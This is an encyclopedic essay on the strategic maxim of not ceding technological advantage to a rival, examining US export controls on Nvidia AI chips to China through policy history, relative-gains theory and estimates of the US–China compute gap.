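# The principle of not ceding technological advantage to a rival, and its application to AI chips

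## The principle and the chip sales it is used to judge

The principle of not ceding technological advantage holds that a state should not unilaterally give up a competitive advantage to a rival. It is a maxim of grand strategy, the planning by which a state uses its military, economic and diplomatic means for long-term security. The reasoning could apply to any strategic technology, but since 2025 the dispute has mostly concerned the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), which American companies design and Chinese companies want to buy.

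Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave the principle its present wording in *America Hands China an AI Advantage*, published in The Dispatch in August 2025. President Trump had just confirmed that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could sell its H20 processor to China. Sobolik objected that "not unilaterally ceding a competitive advantage to the enemy" is a "baseline best practice" for any grand strategy, and that AI computing is such an advantage for the United States.

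### What kind of claim it is

As a "best practice," the maxim is advice about what usually serves a government's interest, and it should be judged by its results. It is separate from American export law, which lets officials approve or refuse a sale, so a sale can be legal but still foolish by Sobolik's standard. The maxim also differs from norms that states enforce on one another, such as diplomatic immunity. A government that violates diplomatic immunity can expect other states to retaliate, but no state retaliates against a government for giving away its own lead, which benefits the rival, so the only penalty is the loss of that lead.

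A person can therefore accept the principle and still favor a particular sale, and one profitable exception does not refute it. The word "baseline" suggests a default, which leaves the burden of proof with whoever wants to sell. Sobolik did not say how much proof is needed, but he wrote that there is no fact-based national security argument for selling AI chips to China.

His argument depends partly on the word "enemy", which is stronger than "rival". The harm from strengthening an enemy hardly needs arguing, but if China is a rival with which the United States also trades and negotiates, someone has to show how the chips would do damage.

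### The argument in premises

Sobolik wrote an opinion essay and did not number his steps. Set out in order, they are these:

1. The United States leads in AI computing.
2. The lead matters.
3. Selling AI chips to China gives part of the lead away.
4. Nothing adequate comes back.
5. The buyer is a rival that will use the chips against the seller.
6. So the United States should refuse the sale.

On the first premise, Sobolik conceded that China has many advantages in talent and energy, and said the American lead was in chip design and processing speed. That makes chips the thing to guard, but it also makes his whole argument depend on one component.

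For the second, he pointed to weapons. Pentagon officials said in June 2025 that they had used supercomputers to develop the GBU-57, the "bunker buster" bomb that American forces dropped on Iranian nuclear sites. The example shows that computing power is useful to an army, but not that a lead in computing power is decisive.

His best evidence for the third premise comes from the buyers. The chief executive of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, said in 2023 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. An executive at Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, made a similar complaint in April 2025. These statements carry some weight because they run against the speakers' interest. Admitting that the controls hurt gives Washington a reason to keep them.

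On the fourth premise, Sobolik judged that the government's share of the revenue was trivial compared with the computing power China would gain. He also rejected the benefit claimed by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that sales would keep China dependent on outdated American technology. On the fifth premise, he cited news reports that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, had tried to obtain the H20. He also cited a 2021 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that examined 343 PLA contracts involving AI.

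The conclusion also depends on two assumptions beyond these five premises. The first is that refusing the sale would keep the computing power out of Chinese hands, and the second is that refusal would not harm the United States more than the sale does. Sobolik addressed the first only in part, by noting that the H20 outperformed Chinese alternatives, and barely discussed the second. The following sections examine each premise and both assumptions.

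### What an AI chip does

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a chip, or semiconductor, as generally smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components that store, move and process data. Unlike ordinary computer processors, AI chips perform enormous numbers of calculations at the same time, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Most descend from the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which Nvidia introduced in 1999 for computer games.

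A modern AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Running the model means multiplying those weights by other numbers that represent the input. AI suits this hardware because most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so thousands can run at the same time.

Training sets a model's weights. The developer feeds the model examples, measures its errors, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. This can take a very large number of operations. In January 2025 the US government set a regulatory threshold for models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A processor that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need over 3,000 years to perform that many. Developers therefore link thousands of chips together, so the speed of the links matters as well as the speed of each chip.

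Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question or guide a drone. One answer takes little computing compared with training, but a popular service produces billions of them. The chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory to produce each word, so fast memory often matters more for inference than fast arithmetic. This is why AI chips come with high-bandwidth memory, a specialized component that is itself in short supply.

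Few companies can take part in this industry. Nvidia and its American competitor AMD design chips and leave the manufacturing to others. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's chips. The most advanced factories depend on lithography machines from ASML, in the Netherlands, which is not allowed to sell its best models to China. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend series of chips, and SMIC is the leading manufacturer.

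### What an export control is

Export controls forbid certain sales abroad or require a government licence for them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's report *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) describes the main instruments. BIS keeps one list of controlled items and another, the Entity List, of foreign buyers it considers a danger. Another rule extends American jurisdiction to goods that foreign firms make with American technology, so the controls can apply to a factory in Taiwan.

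Exports that require a licence can still be approved. BIS weighs each application under a stated policy, and the chance of approval depends mostly on that policy. A "presumption of denial" means the exporter should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" gives officials wide discretion.

Such controls need a threshold, and companies design products to stay within it. After BIS controlled Nvidia's A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia made versions for China with slower links between chips, 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, for its language model. BIS later based the threshold on a chip's total processing performance and its performance density. Nvidia then made the H20, which has fewer processing cores than the H100 but keeps very fast memory.

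That history explains why people disagreed about how good the H20 was. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, called it Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, and Huang told Trump it was obsolete. Sobolik replied in The Dispatch that it was the company's most powerful chip for inference. The H20 is weak for training and good for inference, so each side could cite a measure that supported its view. Sobolik's claim goes too far, and it is hard to reconcile with his own description of Blackwell, a newer Nvidia line, as the company's most advanced. But the third premise requires only that the H20 be better than what Chinese firms could otherwise get, and its rank among Nvidia's chips doesn't settle that.

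### US policy from 2022 to 2026

Unless an entry names another source, the dates below follow the Congressional Research Service.

- October 2022: BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips bound for China, and for equipment to make advanced chips.
- October 2023: BIS extends the controls to the modified chips Nvidia had designed for China.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announces in May that it will withdraw the rule, and never applies it.
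- April 2025: BIS requires a licence for the H20 and turns down Nvidia's application.
- July and August 2025: The administration reverses itself. It assures Nvidia in July that H20 sales can resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, and in August BIS approves the H20 and AMD's MI308, with the government taking a share of the proceeds.
- November 2025: BIS reportedly refuses a licence for the B30, a reduced Blackwell chip.
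- 8 December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers.
- January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Conditions include testing by an outside laboratory in the United States and a cap on China's share of the chips produced.
- 19 November 2026: A rule on remote access to American chips in foreign data centers takes effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time.
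- 3 December 2026: Huang testifies before the Senate Banking Committee.

More was at stake in the H200 decision than in the H20 deal that Sobolik wrote about. Chris McGuire, one of three specialists writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, said the H200 was more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip then available in China. McGuire wrote that the policy since 2022 had been to keep "as large of a lead as possible", and that the decision effectively ended it. Michael Horowitz, another contributor, called the decision a "unilateral concession", wording close to Sobolik's own.

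That vocabulary had reached the Senate by the time of the hearing, which the Senate Banking Committee titled *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. Tim Scott, its Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He did not think it mattered whether people called China a competitor or an adversary, since the race would have a winner either way. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said she had met no American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. Both senators treated the fifth premise as common ground. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman,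 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee wants to hear from Lutnick on 17 December and has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear.

Congress has several bills before it, which the Congressional Research Service still described as proposals on 2 December 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of American chips over the internet, has gone furthest, having passed the House in January 2026. Another bill would write the main chip controls of 2022 and 2023 into statute, so that a president could not loosen them by changing a regulation. Others would have the Commerce Department set standards for security mechanisms on chips, or raise the maximum civil penalty for an unlawful export from $300,000 to $1.2 million. The current Congress is in its final weeks, and bills it does not pass will lapse.

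### What the government has licensed and what has arrived

In November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released BIS's licensing records for December 2025 through May 2026. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for less than a third of the approved chips.

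An approval permits shipment, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped" and do not confirm any delivery, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) pointed out. The main obstacle since then has been the Chinese government, which runs its own approval process for imports of advanced chips. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing was withholding permission for large-scale imports, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, took the first deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, though most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. AMD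 began shipping its MI308 to China in late 2025.

American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse legally counts as exported to China even though a laboratory in Beijing still cannot use it. Counting export approvals as advantage ceded therefore gives too high a figure, at least for now. A reliable count of deliveries is harder to find, partly because BIS last published its annual report on trade with China in 2022.

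The H200 may not remain the main chip traded. In September 2026 Nvidia released the RTX Pro 5500, an office workstation chip that can also do AI work and may fall in a gray area of the American thresholds. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have reportedly ordered up to 3 million, and Chinese regulators were considering whether to allow the purchases.

### The main camps

Sobolik, McGuire and prominent members of both parties in Congress want to keep advanced chips from China to preserve the American lead. Huang and others who favor wider sales want Chinese developers to keep relying on American technology. The Trump administration has licensed sales of older chips but held back Blackwell. Some critics of the controls mainly object that refusing sales pushes China to build its own chip industry sooner. The Chinese government limits purchases of American chips so that Huawei and other domestic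 makers keep a market.

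## Why a profitable sale can leave the seller weaker

Rulers restricted sales to their enemies long before anyone wrote a theory of it. In 805 Charlemagne forbade merchants to carry weapons and mail coats for sale among the Slavs and Avars on his eastern frontier. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council, an assembly of the Catholic Church, excommunicated Christians who supplied Muslim powers with arms, iron or timber for galleys. Iron and timber were also used for ploughs and houses, so the bishops were regulating what are now called dual-use goods. Later popes widened the ban to nearly all trade with Egypt, but in the fourteenth century they granted Venice licences to trade there in goods with no military use.

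Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that "defence, however, is of much more importance than opulence." He was defending the Navigation Acts, which reserved much of England's carrying trade for English ships. He accepted that the acts cost the country money by keeping foreign buyers and sellers away, but he thought the loss was justified to weaken the Dutch at sea. In Smith's lifetime Britain also banned exports of textile machinery. Disagreements over a particular sale are usually about how much wealth a state should give up for a given amount of safety, which Smith's ranking does not settle.

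The most quoted version of this idea is a saying attributed to Lenin, that the capitalists will sell us the rope with which we will hang them. Researchers who searched Lenin's published works did not find it. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, the exiled Soviet novelist, told a version of the story in a 1975 speech in Washington but gave no source. The closest thing to a documentary source is a 1961 memoir by the painter Yuri Annenkov, who said he had copied some of Lenin's private notes in Moscow soon after Lenin's death. In Annenkov's text, Western capitalists supply the credit and equipment that rebuild the Soviet arms industry, and so prepare their own suicide. The text does not mention a rope, and no original of the notes is known. The Soviet Union did buy a great deal of Western technology, but the saying is poor evidence of what Lenin thought about it.

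### Absolute and relative gains

A state's absolute gain from an exchange is how much better off it is than without it. Its relative gain is how much it gains compared with the other side. Both sides of a sale normally gain in absolute terms, or they would not agree to it, but one can still fall behind the other.

Political scientists argued in the 1980s and 1990s about which kind of gain governments care about. As Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, described the two camps, neoliberal institutionalists assumed that states look mainly at their absolute gains and were hopeful about cooperation, while structural realists thought that states worry about relative gains and expected more conflict. Joseph Grieco, a realist, gave the second view a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

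U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the seller's gain, W is the rival's gain, and k is the seller's sensitivity to the gap between them. U is the deal's value to the seller after accounting for that gap. If k is zero, only the seller's own gain counts.

Suppose a sale brings the seller 10 and the rival 14, a gap of 4. If the seller gives that gap a weight of k = 1, the sale is worth 10 − 4 = 6, and the seller goes ahead. With k = 3, it is worth 10 − 12 = −2, and the seller refuses, giving up a gain of 10.

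The general condition takes a few lines of algebra. If refusal leaves both sides with nothing, the seller should accept whenever U is greater than zero:

V − kW + kV > 0

V(1 + k) > kW

V/W > k/(1 + k)

The seller therefore needs to gain at least a certain fraction of what the rival gains, and that fraction rises with k. In the example, V/W is 10/14, or about 0.71.

| Sensitivity k | V/W must exceed | Value of the sale when V = 10 and W = 14 |
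|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −26 |

Even a very sensitive seller accepts a deal in which it gains as much as the rival, because the fraction never reaches 1. When the seller gains more than the rival, the gap term in the formula turns positive and the deal becomes worth more than V, so the seller places extra value on pulling ahead. This fits poorly with Grieco's own description of states as "defensive positionalists", which mainly want to avoid falling behind.

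Grieco expected k to be higher toward a long-standing adversary than toward an ally, higher in security matters than in economic ones, and higher where gains convert easily into power. By all three measures, the United States should have a high k when selling AI chips to China. Ordinary people also seem somewhat sensitive to relative gains. In *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, Yeung and Quek ran a survey experiment during the US-China trade war and found that when both sides gain from trade, people want their own side to gain more.

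Estimating V and W is harder than choosing k. Scholars usually measure both in dollars. Mariya Grinberg, a political scientist at MIT, objects in *Trade in War* (2025) that a million dollars' worth of chairs is hardly the same as a million dollars' worth of microchips, because the chips go into other products and generate far more than their price. The sale price of chips is therefore a fair starting point for V but a bad one for W. The buyer pays that price because the computing is worth more to it.

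### Why the firm leaves the danger out of its price

Companies make most of these sales, and their decisions can differ from what the country needs. Joanne Gowa explained why in her mid-1990s book *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade*. Trade lets each country concentrate on what it produces best, so it can have the same goods with fewer workers and machines and use the rest to make weapons. Gowa called this effect of trade on the other side's military power a security externality. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction, such as factory smoke that reaches the neighbors.

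Suppose a company would make a profit of 10 on a sale, and its country would then have to spend 12 more on defense to be as safe as before. The country is worse off by 2. But the company pays for the extra defense only through its taxes, and if it pays a thousandth of all taxes, its share is 0.012. It still comes out ahead by almost 10, so it sells. Refusing the sale would do little good if a competitor would take the order. This can happen without anyone in the company being greedy or disloyal, contrary to what the rope saying implies.

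Only a government can make the company take the military harm into account, by refusing a licence or taxing the sale. The share of chip revenue that the US government arranged to take in August 2025 resembles such a tax, but it would correct the externality only if it roughly matched the harm.

Even sales of civilian goods can create this externality because, as Grinberg notes, following the economist Thomas Schelling, imports of any kind free the buyer's own factories to make something else. Taken literally, this argument would rule out all trade with a rival, even in toys, so applying it requires some way to rank products by how dangerous they are to sell. Chips rank high because the buyer can use them directly for military computing as well as profit from them.

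The same reasoning makes trade with an ally attractive, since the ally's added strength helps the seller. We would therefore expect countries to trade more with their allies than with others. But *Defense Pacts and International Trade* (Long, 2003) noted that earlier studies of alliances and trade had produced inconsistent findings.

### Where the argument weakens

Powell objects that k, a state's sensitivity to the gap, depends on the military situation and can change while states' aims stay the same. In his simple game-theoretic model, states want only absolute gains, but they still behave as though the gap matters if the side that gains more can later use force to exploit its advantage. If each side would lose so much by fighting that neither would try it, the rival can't use its extra gain as a threat, and cooperation becomes possible again.

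China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and an all-out war would ruin them, which should lower k. But both militaries prepare for a possible war over Taiwan, so force is still an option. By Powell's reasoning, a chip sale would then be dangerous to the extent that the computing power could affect a limited war of that kind or either side's confidence that it could win one.

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that worries about relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more. Adding a third state to Grieco's example shows why. The seller gains 10, the buyer 14 and the bystander nothing, so the seller ends up 4 behind the buyer and 10 ahead of the bystander. If it cares equally about both, it is 3 ahead on average. The sale is then worth 10 + 3k to the seller, where k is its sensitivity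 to relative gains, and this is positive however sensitive it is.

That result depends on the seller fearing the bystander as much as the buyer. Washington does not treat a lead over Brazil as making up for a loss to China, and in AI the United States and China are close to the two-state case that Snidal treated as the exception. According to a project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, Snidal also modelled only two states cooperating at a time, and his conclusion fails for public goods. That objection matters little here because a chip sale is a deal between two parties.

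Third states matter more as alternative suppliers. If the bystander would make the sale instead, a seller that refuses gets 0 while the rival still gets 14. The formula then gives −14k, which is −42 when k = 3, compared with −2 for selling. Refusal makes sense in Grieco's framework only if it keeps some of W from the rival.

Liberman (1996) argued in *Trading with the Enemy* that after the Cold War, with several great powers and shifting alliances, a state could rarely make itself safer by cutting back economic cooperation, and that economic conflict could make a potential threat worse. The first point holds less well now that the contest has narrowed toward two powers, but the second still fully applies to them.

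James Morrow answered the relative gains argument in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?* (1997) by pointing out that a state which gains less from trade than its rival can still spend part of its gain to offset the rival's military spending. Suppose the seller gains V, the rival gains W and spends a share s of it on arms, and a dollar of the seller's defense spending cancels a dollar of the rival's. The seller then has to spend sW, and it comes out ahead if V > sW, or V/W > s.

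This is Grieco's threshold with s in place of k/(1 + k). A seller with k = 1 acts as if the rival will spend half of its gain on weapons, and a seller with k = 3 acts as if the rival will spend three quarters. Large powers in peacetime usually spend less than a tenth of their national income on defense. If China spent a tenth of its gain of 14 on weapons, the United States could match that with 1.4 of its own gain and keep 8.6. Morrow concluded that concern with relative gains should not block trade even between rivals.

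The calculation works well for soybeans but less well for chips, and Morrow anticipated some of the reasons. According to Grinberg's summary, he made exceptions for gains that are highly unequal and for gains that the rival can secretly turn into military advantage. Outsiders can count missile silos in satellite images, but a data center looks much the same whether it is used for running a shopping assistant or planning an air campaign, so the seller may not know what it has to match. It is also far from certain that a dollar of defense spending offsets a dollar's worth of computing. And the profit from the sale belongs to Nvidia's shareholders, so the US government can spend only the part it collects on defense.

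### What states do when their rival is an enemy

If governments follow the principle, trade between rivals should stop when they go to war. Barbieri and Levy tested this in *Sleeping with the Enemy* (1999) by comparing trade trends before, during and after wars between seven pairs of states since 1870. In most cases, war had no significant effect on trade. Trade fell temporarily in some wars, but often rose afterward.

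Anderton and Carter (2001) disagreed in *The Impact of War on Trade*. They observed that none of the seven pairs consisted of major powers, ran further tests and concluded that war does disrupt trade. Barbieri and Levy (2001) replied that these results gave only mixed support for that conclusion. In *Collateral Damage* (2005), Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor studied almost every country with usable records since 1870 and found that war caused large and lasting losses of trade. Their study is the stronger one on sample size alone.

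But all such work relies on incomplete trade data. As Grinberg points out, trade figures between warring states are often missing, and researchers commonly fill the gaps with zeros. The figures also leave out goods that travel through neutral countries. And when recorded trade falls, the cause may be submarines and closed ports rather than a decision to stop selling. To learn whether governments follow the principle, one has to look at what trade they allowed.

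Grinberg did that for Britain in the First World War. Her explanation, in *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* (2021), starts from the time an enemy needs to turn a purchase into military strength, which she calls its conversion time. A rifle can go straight to the front. Raw gems first have to become jewelry, which someone has to sell and tax before the money can buy rifles. If the war will be over by then, the sale cannot affect the fighting. The government also asks how much revenue it would lose by cutting off the product, and how much it can afford to lose given what is at stake in the war. Together these questions give a simple rule:

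| | Enemy can convert the product before the war ends | Enemy cannot convert it in time |
|---|---|---|
| **State can afford to lose the trade** | Ban | Allow |
| **State cannot afford to lose the trade** | Allow | Allow |

Only one of the four combinations leads to a ban. More products fall into that combination as a war continues or becomes a struggle for survival.

British officials reasoned in much this way before the war. A committee set up in 1911 to plan trade policy for a war with Germany sorted goods into arms, "innocent" civilian goods, and food and raw materials. The committee unanimously agreed to ban arms and allow innocent goods. It also recommended banning raw materials, but the Cabinet refused. Grinberg argues that this refusal was consistent with the short war that planners expected. Losing German imports would also have hurt Britain. In 1910 they were worth £58 million,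 a little under a tenth of all British imports, and included most of the dyes that the textile industry used.

When war came, Britain banned direct trade with Germany, largely because it feared public anger, but allowed most indirect trade through neutral countries. It also licensed some merchants to buy directly from Germany products they could not get elsewhere. At the outset it restricted only about 20 percent of the products it would eventually bar from reaching the enemy, and a year later about half were still legal. The last of the trade ended on 1 October 1918, less than six weeks before the armistice.

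Grinberg collected every export ban in the official gazette. The bans covered 2,714 product descriptions, 966 of which Britain barred specifically from reaching the enemy. On average, finished goods stayed legal for about nine months, intermediate goods for 12, raw materials for 18, and substitutes, which manufacturers turn to when the usual materials run out, for 24. For example, Britain banned military saddles and harnesses at the start of the war, the leather for them in October 1914, and their metal fittings in July 1915, but merchants could legally supply harness-making machines until December 1917.

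Britain banned products faster when news from the front pointed to a longer war. In the spring of 1915, Prime Minister Asquith expected success in the Dardanelles to end the war by June, and Britain banned about six more products a month. After the campaign failed and the Cabinet began to think the war might last until 1916 or 1917, the rate rose to 30 a month.

This is good evidence that officials thought about timing, although it comes from one country. Grinberg could not measure conversion times directly, so she used a product's place in the manufacturing process instead. She left the effect of each product on state revenue for later research, so the product data test only half of her theory.

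Such a policy can go badly wrong when a government applies it but misjudges how long the war will last, as Britain and Germany both did. British planners thought machine guns useful only in a war of attrition and did not expect one, so Britain did not prohibit their export to the enemy until February 1915. In 1917, German leaders believed that unrestricted submarine warfare would win the war within six months, so they allowed exports of militarily sensitive dyes directly to enemy countries at very high prices, according to Grinberg's book.

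Her other cases suggest that Britain was not unusual. In the Crimean War of the 1850s, Britain expected a short war far from home and allowed wide trade with Russia, while Russia expected a long war on its own soil and banned whatever trade it could spare. In 1999 the United States let most trade with Serbia continue because it expected a few days of bombing to be enough, then tightened its policy when the campaign ran past a month. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Washington first banned exports that were immediately useful in battle and only later banned intermediate goods and raw materials. Some trade between the United States and Russia remained almost three years into that war.

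Grinberg also found that governments do cut off all trade with an enemy under some conditions. Until the mid-nineteenth century, a navy could seize enemy goods on neutral ships, so a full ban could cut an enemy off from world trade. The Declaration of Paris of 1856 protected most such cargoes, and after that a country that stopped selling mainly lost its customers to neutral competitors. When the United Nations imposed an embargo on Iraq in 1990, all its members had to take part, so there were again no neutrals to take over the trade, and direct trade between the United States and Iraq stopped. States appear to follow the principle most strictly when no one else can make the sale.

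### From wartime to a long rivalry

Grinberg warns against applying the rule directly to chips by comparing the time China needs to make military use of a processor with the time until a possible war. In wartime, the enemy's gains matter less after the war's expected end, but a peacetime rivalry has no expected end, so a product is no longer safe to sell just because the rival would be slow to put it to military use. A peacetime ban also has to last indefinitely, because the rival can catch up as soon as it lapses. And in peacetime a government cannot tell as easily whether the rival will spend its gains on weapons or on keeping its own supporters happy.

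Grinberg thinks these differences mostly favor continued trade. Without a blockade, the rival can usually buy elsewhere, so a ban mainly raises its costs. For a ban to be worthwhile, those higher costs have to outweigh the seller's lost market and the profits that go to third countries, which she calls "a very high bar to clear". She uses similar arguments in *The paradox of wartime commerce* (2026) to criticize calls for the United States to decouple its economy from China's. She also expects any war between the two countries to be short because both have nuclear weapons, so she thinks much of their trade would continue during it.

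The expectation of a short war is less reassuring for chips than for raw materials. A processor is closer to a finished good than to a raw material, because it needs only a data center and electricity to run a model. One delivered during a six-week war would probably arrive too late to matter, but one delivered three years earlier would already be in use. In a short war, the two sides would fight largely with what they had bought and built beforehand, so peacetime sales matter most.

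Grinberg argues that American controls on AI chips raise China's costs without denying it the technology. She reasons that CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc, has no equivalent today, so a third party will profit in place of the United States. She underrates how few suppliers there are, and American rules already apply to TSMC's factories in Taiwan. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy an Nvidia chip has to turn to smugglers, rent computers abroad or buy from Huawei, and none of these is comparable to buying the same goods from a neutral merchant in 1914.

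## When a lead in computing power is decisive

Few companies can make a comparable AI chip, so an American refusal to sell can keep some computing power out of China. The value of refusing depends on Sobolik's second premise, that a lead in computing power matters.

An advantage is anything that helps one side in a contest, and each side usually has several. For example, China produced more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2024, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*, while the United States has more and better chips. A lead is how far one side is ahead of the other in one technology. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to settle a military or economic contest before the rival can catch up.

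Whether a lead is decisive depends on both how long the leader needs to win and how long the rival needs to catch up. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but its leaders were unwilling to start a war to exploit that lead, and the contest with the Soviet Union went on for another four decades.

Whether a lead is decisive also depends on when the contest takes place. Michael Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, expects the competition for AI markets to be a marathon but thinks the military competition could peak sooner. Many American military leaders believe that Xi Jinping wants China to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027. A lead that ends by 2032 could therefore decide the military contest but hardly matter in the commercial one.

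Sobolik's maxim covers any competitive advantage, decisive or not, but the difference affects what is worth accepting in exchange. Money or a concession on some other issue could be enough for part of an ordinary advantage, while it is hard to think of anything that would be enough for a decisive one.

### Years, quality and quantity

A lead in chips can mean being years ahead, having better chips, or having more of them. A rival can be behind on one of these measures and ahead on another. If it has three times as many chips as the leader, each half as powerful, it is behind in quality but has one and a half times the total computing power.

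The American lead looks long when measured in years. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that Nvidia released the H200 in March 2024 and that Huawei does not expect to match it until late 2027, about three and a half years later. For chip manufacturing as a whole, the Atlantic Council reports estimates of five to fifteen years.

Nvidia's lead over Huawei in quality per chip depends on which chips one compares. David Feith of the Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. But the H200, the chip for sale, has only about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Huang has said that China is "very, very close". Blablová and Rahman, in *Why China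 isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, agreed that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on many measures of computation and data transfer, but they found major bottlenecks and noted that China's top developers rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

The American lead is largest in the quantity of new chips. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028.

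China also has chips that it imported, smuggled or stockpiled, so its share of the world's compute is larger than its share of production. The Atlantic Council put the United States' share of global AI computing power at 74 percent in mid-2025 and China's at 14 percent. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records can help track where they go. Epoch AI used these records to estimate in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported from the same study that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips, so its average chip has a little over half the computing power of the world average.

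China's share did not necessarily fall from 14 to 10 percent in a year. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, about three quarters for the United States and 15 percent for China in May 2025, added up the performance of chip clusters instead of tracking shipments, and such counts miss whatever China does not disclose. The Federal Reserve (2026) described its Chinese figures for July 2025 as lower bounds because they covered only verified systems. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, China would have nearly 50 percent more computing power than the median implies.

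On these shares the American lead is about seven to one. That sounds overwhelming, but it shrinks when converted into time, because the world's stock of compute grows so fast. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, put the growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If R is the ratio between the two countries and g is the yearly growth of China's stock, the number of years China needs to reach today's American level is

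t = ln(R) / ln(g)

With a ratio of R = 7 and China's stock growing by a factor of g = 3.3 each year, China is 1.6 years behind. With R = 10, it is 1.9 years behind. If China's stock only doubles each year, as it might with tight controls, a ratio of seven amounts to 2.8 years. These figures measure how far behind China is and don't predict when it will reach parity, because the United States will have moved further ahead by then.

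### Three rules for keeping a lead

A government can keep its rival a fixed distance behind the frontier by allowing it to buy older products as newer ones appear. It can forbid everything above a fixed level of performance. Or it can seek the largest lead possible, which means lowering the limit whenever the rival finds something useful below it and hindering the rival's own production.

Export rules based on a fixed threshold and a fixed gap diverge over time. Suppose the leader's best chip scores 100, the rival's own best chip scores 20, and both scores double every two years. The fixed-threshold rule forbids the export of any chip that scores above 50, while the fixed-gap rule allows the export of any chip that is at least two years old.

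| Year | Leader's best chip | Rival's own best chip | Best legal export, fixed threshold | Best legal export, two-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 80 | 50 | 200 |
| 6 | 800 | 160 | 50 | 400 |

Both rules allow the same chip at the start, but by year 6 the fixed-gap rule allows a chip eight times as good as the other rule does. Under the fixed gap, the rival always has chips half as good as the leader's, however weak its own industry is, so it benefits from the leader's progress without having to match it.

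Under the fixed threshold, the lead grows from two to one in year 0 to four to one in year 2. Between years 2 and 4, the rival's own chips pass 50 and the threshold stops mattering. The lead then settles at five to one, the ratio between the two industries. To widen it further, the leader has to slow down the rival's factories, which export controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to do.

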